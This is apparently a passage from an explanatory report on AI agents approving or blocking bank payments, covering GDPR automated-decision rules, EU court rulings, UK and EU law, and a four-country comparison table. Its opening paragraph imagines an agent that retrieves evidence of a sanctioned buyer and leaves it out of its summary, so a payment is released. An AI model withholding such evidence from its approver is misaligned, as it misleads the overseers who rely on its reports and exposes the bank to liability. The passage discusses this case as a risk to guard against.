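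An agent can weaken that defense. Suppose it opened a register extract showing that a sanctioned person had bought Voskan Marine, left this out of its summary, and the approver released a payment. The approver wouldn't have known about the sale, but the bank's logs would show that its software had retrieved the evidence. The bank would struggle to argue that it had no cause for suspicion. An employee who ignored the extract would create the same problem, but an agent can open many more records than anyone will read.

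### When an automated system blocks a customer's payment

Ivana, an invented customer in Zagreb, has to pay a €30,000 deposit on a flat by Friday. She has never paid the seller's account before, so the bank's fraud model stops the payment. The agent finds no earlier payments to the seller and proposes rejecting the payment, which the bank's software does without human review. By Monday, the seller has accepted another offer.

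The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a flat probably counts as a similarly significant effect, while a two-hour delay to a €40 refund almost certainly doesn't. Only individuals have this right, so Calder couldn't use it.

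There are exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Ivana can still give her side of the case, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The bank should offer her these rights when it stops the payment, because they are little use to her after the deadline.

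European data protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who rejects whatever the agent marks for rejection doesn't meet that standard, even if the rejection is in the employee's name. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when refusing a loan. In that case, one company produced the score and another decided on the loan, so it is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to an agent and an approver in one bank. If it does, a bank whose approvers nearly always follow the agent may be making automated decisions without realizing it.

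Ivana may also want to know why the bank refused. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A bank that sends customers the agent's account of its reasons should first test whether that account is accurate.

A gate that releases Ivana's payment under preset limits raises few of these problems, because she gets what she asked for. The GDPR therefore gives banks a reason to have people review refusals, and the danger of an irrevocable payment gives them a reason to have people review releases too. A gate that refuses by default addresses only the danger of an irrevocable payment, so it also needs a quick way for customers to reach someone with the power to release the payment.

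Britain has relaxed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organizations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the British rule also applies when a bank's approver only clicks "reject".

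The EU rule that comes closest to requiring a person in payment decisions is in the new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027. It lets banks use AI in customer checks but requires meaningful human intervention in decisions to carry out or refuse an "occasional transaction". An occasional transaction is one outside a continuing business relationship, such as a transfer for someone without an account, so payments for Ivana or Calder wouldn't normally fall under the rule.

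### Four questions in four places

The table includes the United States for comparison. "Guidance" marks anything that isn't binding.

| Place | Must a person approve each release? | Who is accountable? | What must the bank record? | What must it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No. Guidance from IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions such as payments | The bank, including for vendors' AI (guidance) | The agent's identity and actions (guidance) | Whether the agent asks for approval, and whether human oversight works (guidance) |
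| United Kingdom | No | The bank and the responsible senior manager | Senior managers' responsibilities, and proof that it authenticated disputed payments | Resilience in severe scenarios. Independent validation of models (guidance) |
| European Union | No, but occasional transactions will need meaningful human intervention from July 2027 | The bank, with ultimate responsibility for technology risk on its management body | Who did what in its systems, changes to them, and proof that it authenticated disputed payments | Systems behind critical or important functions, at least once a year |
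| United States | No | The bank | Sanctions records for ten years, and proof that it followed agreed security procedures if it relies on them | Nothing specific to agents. Guidance on testing models excludes them |
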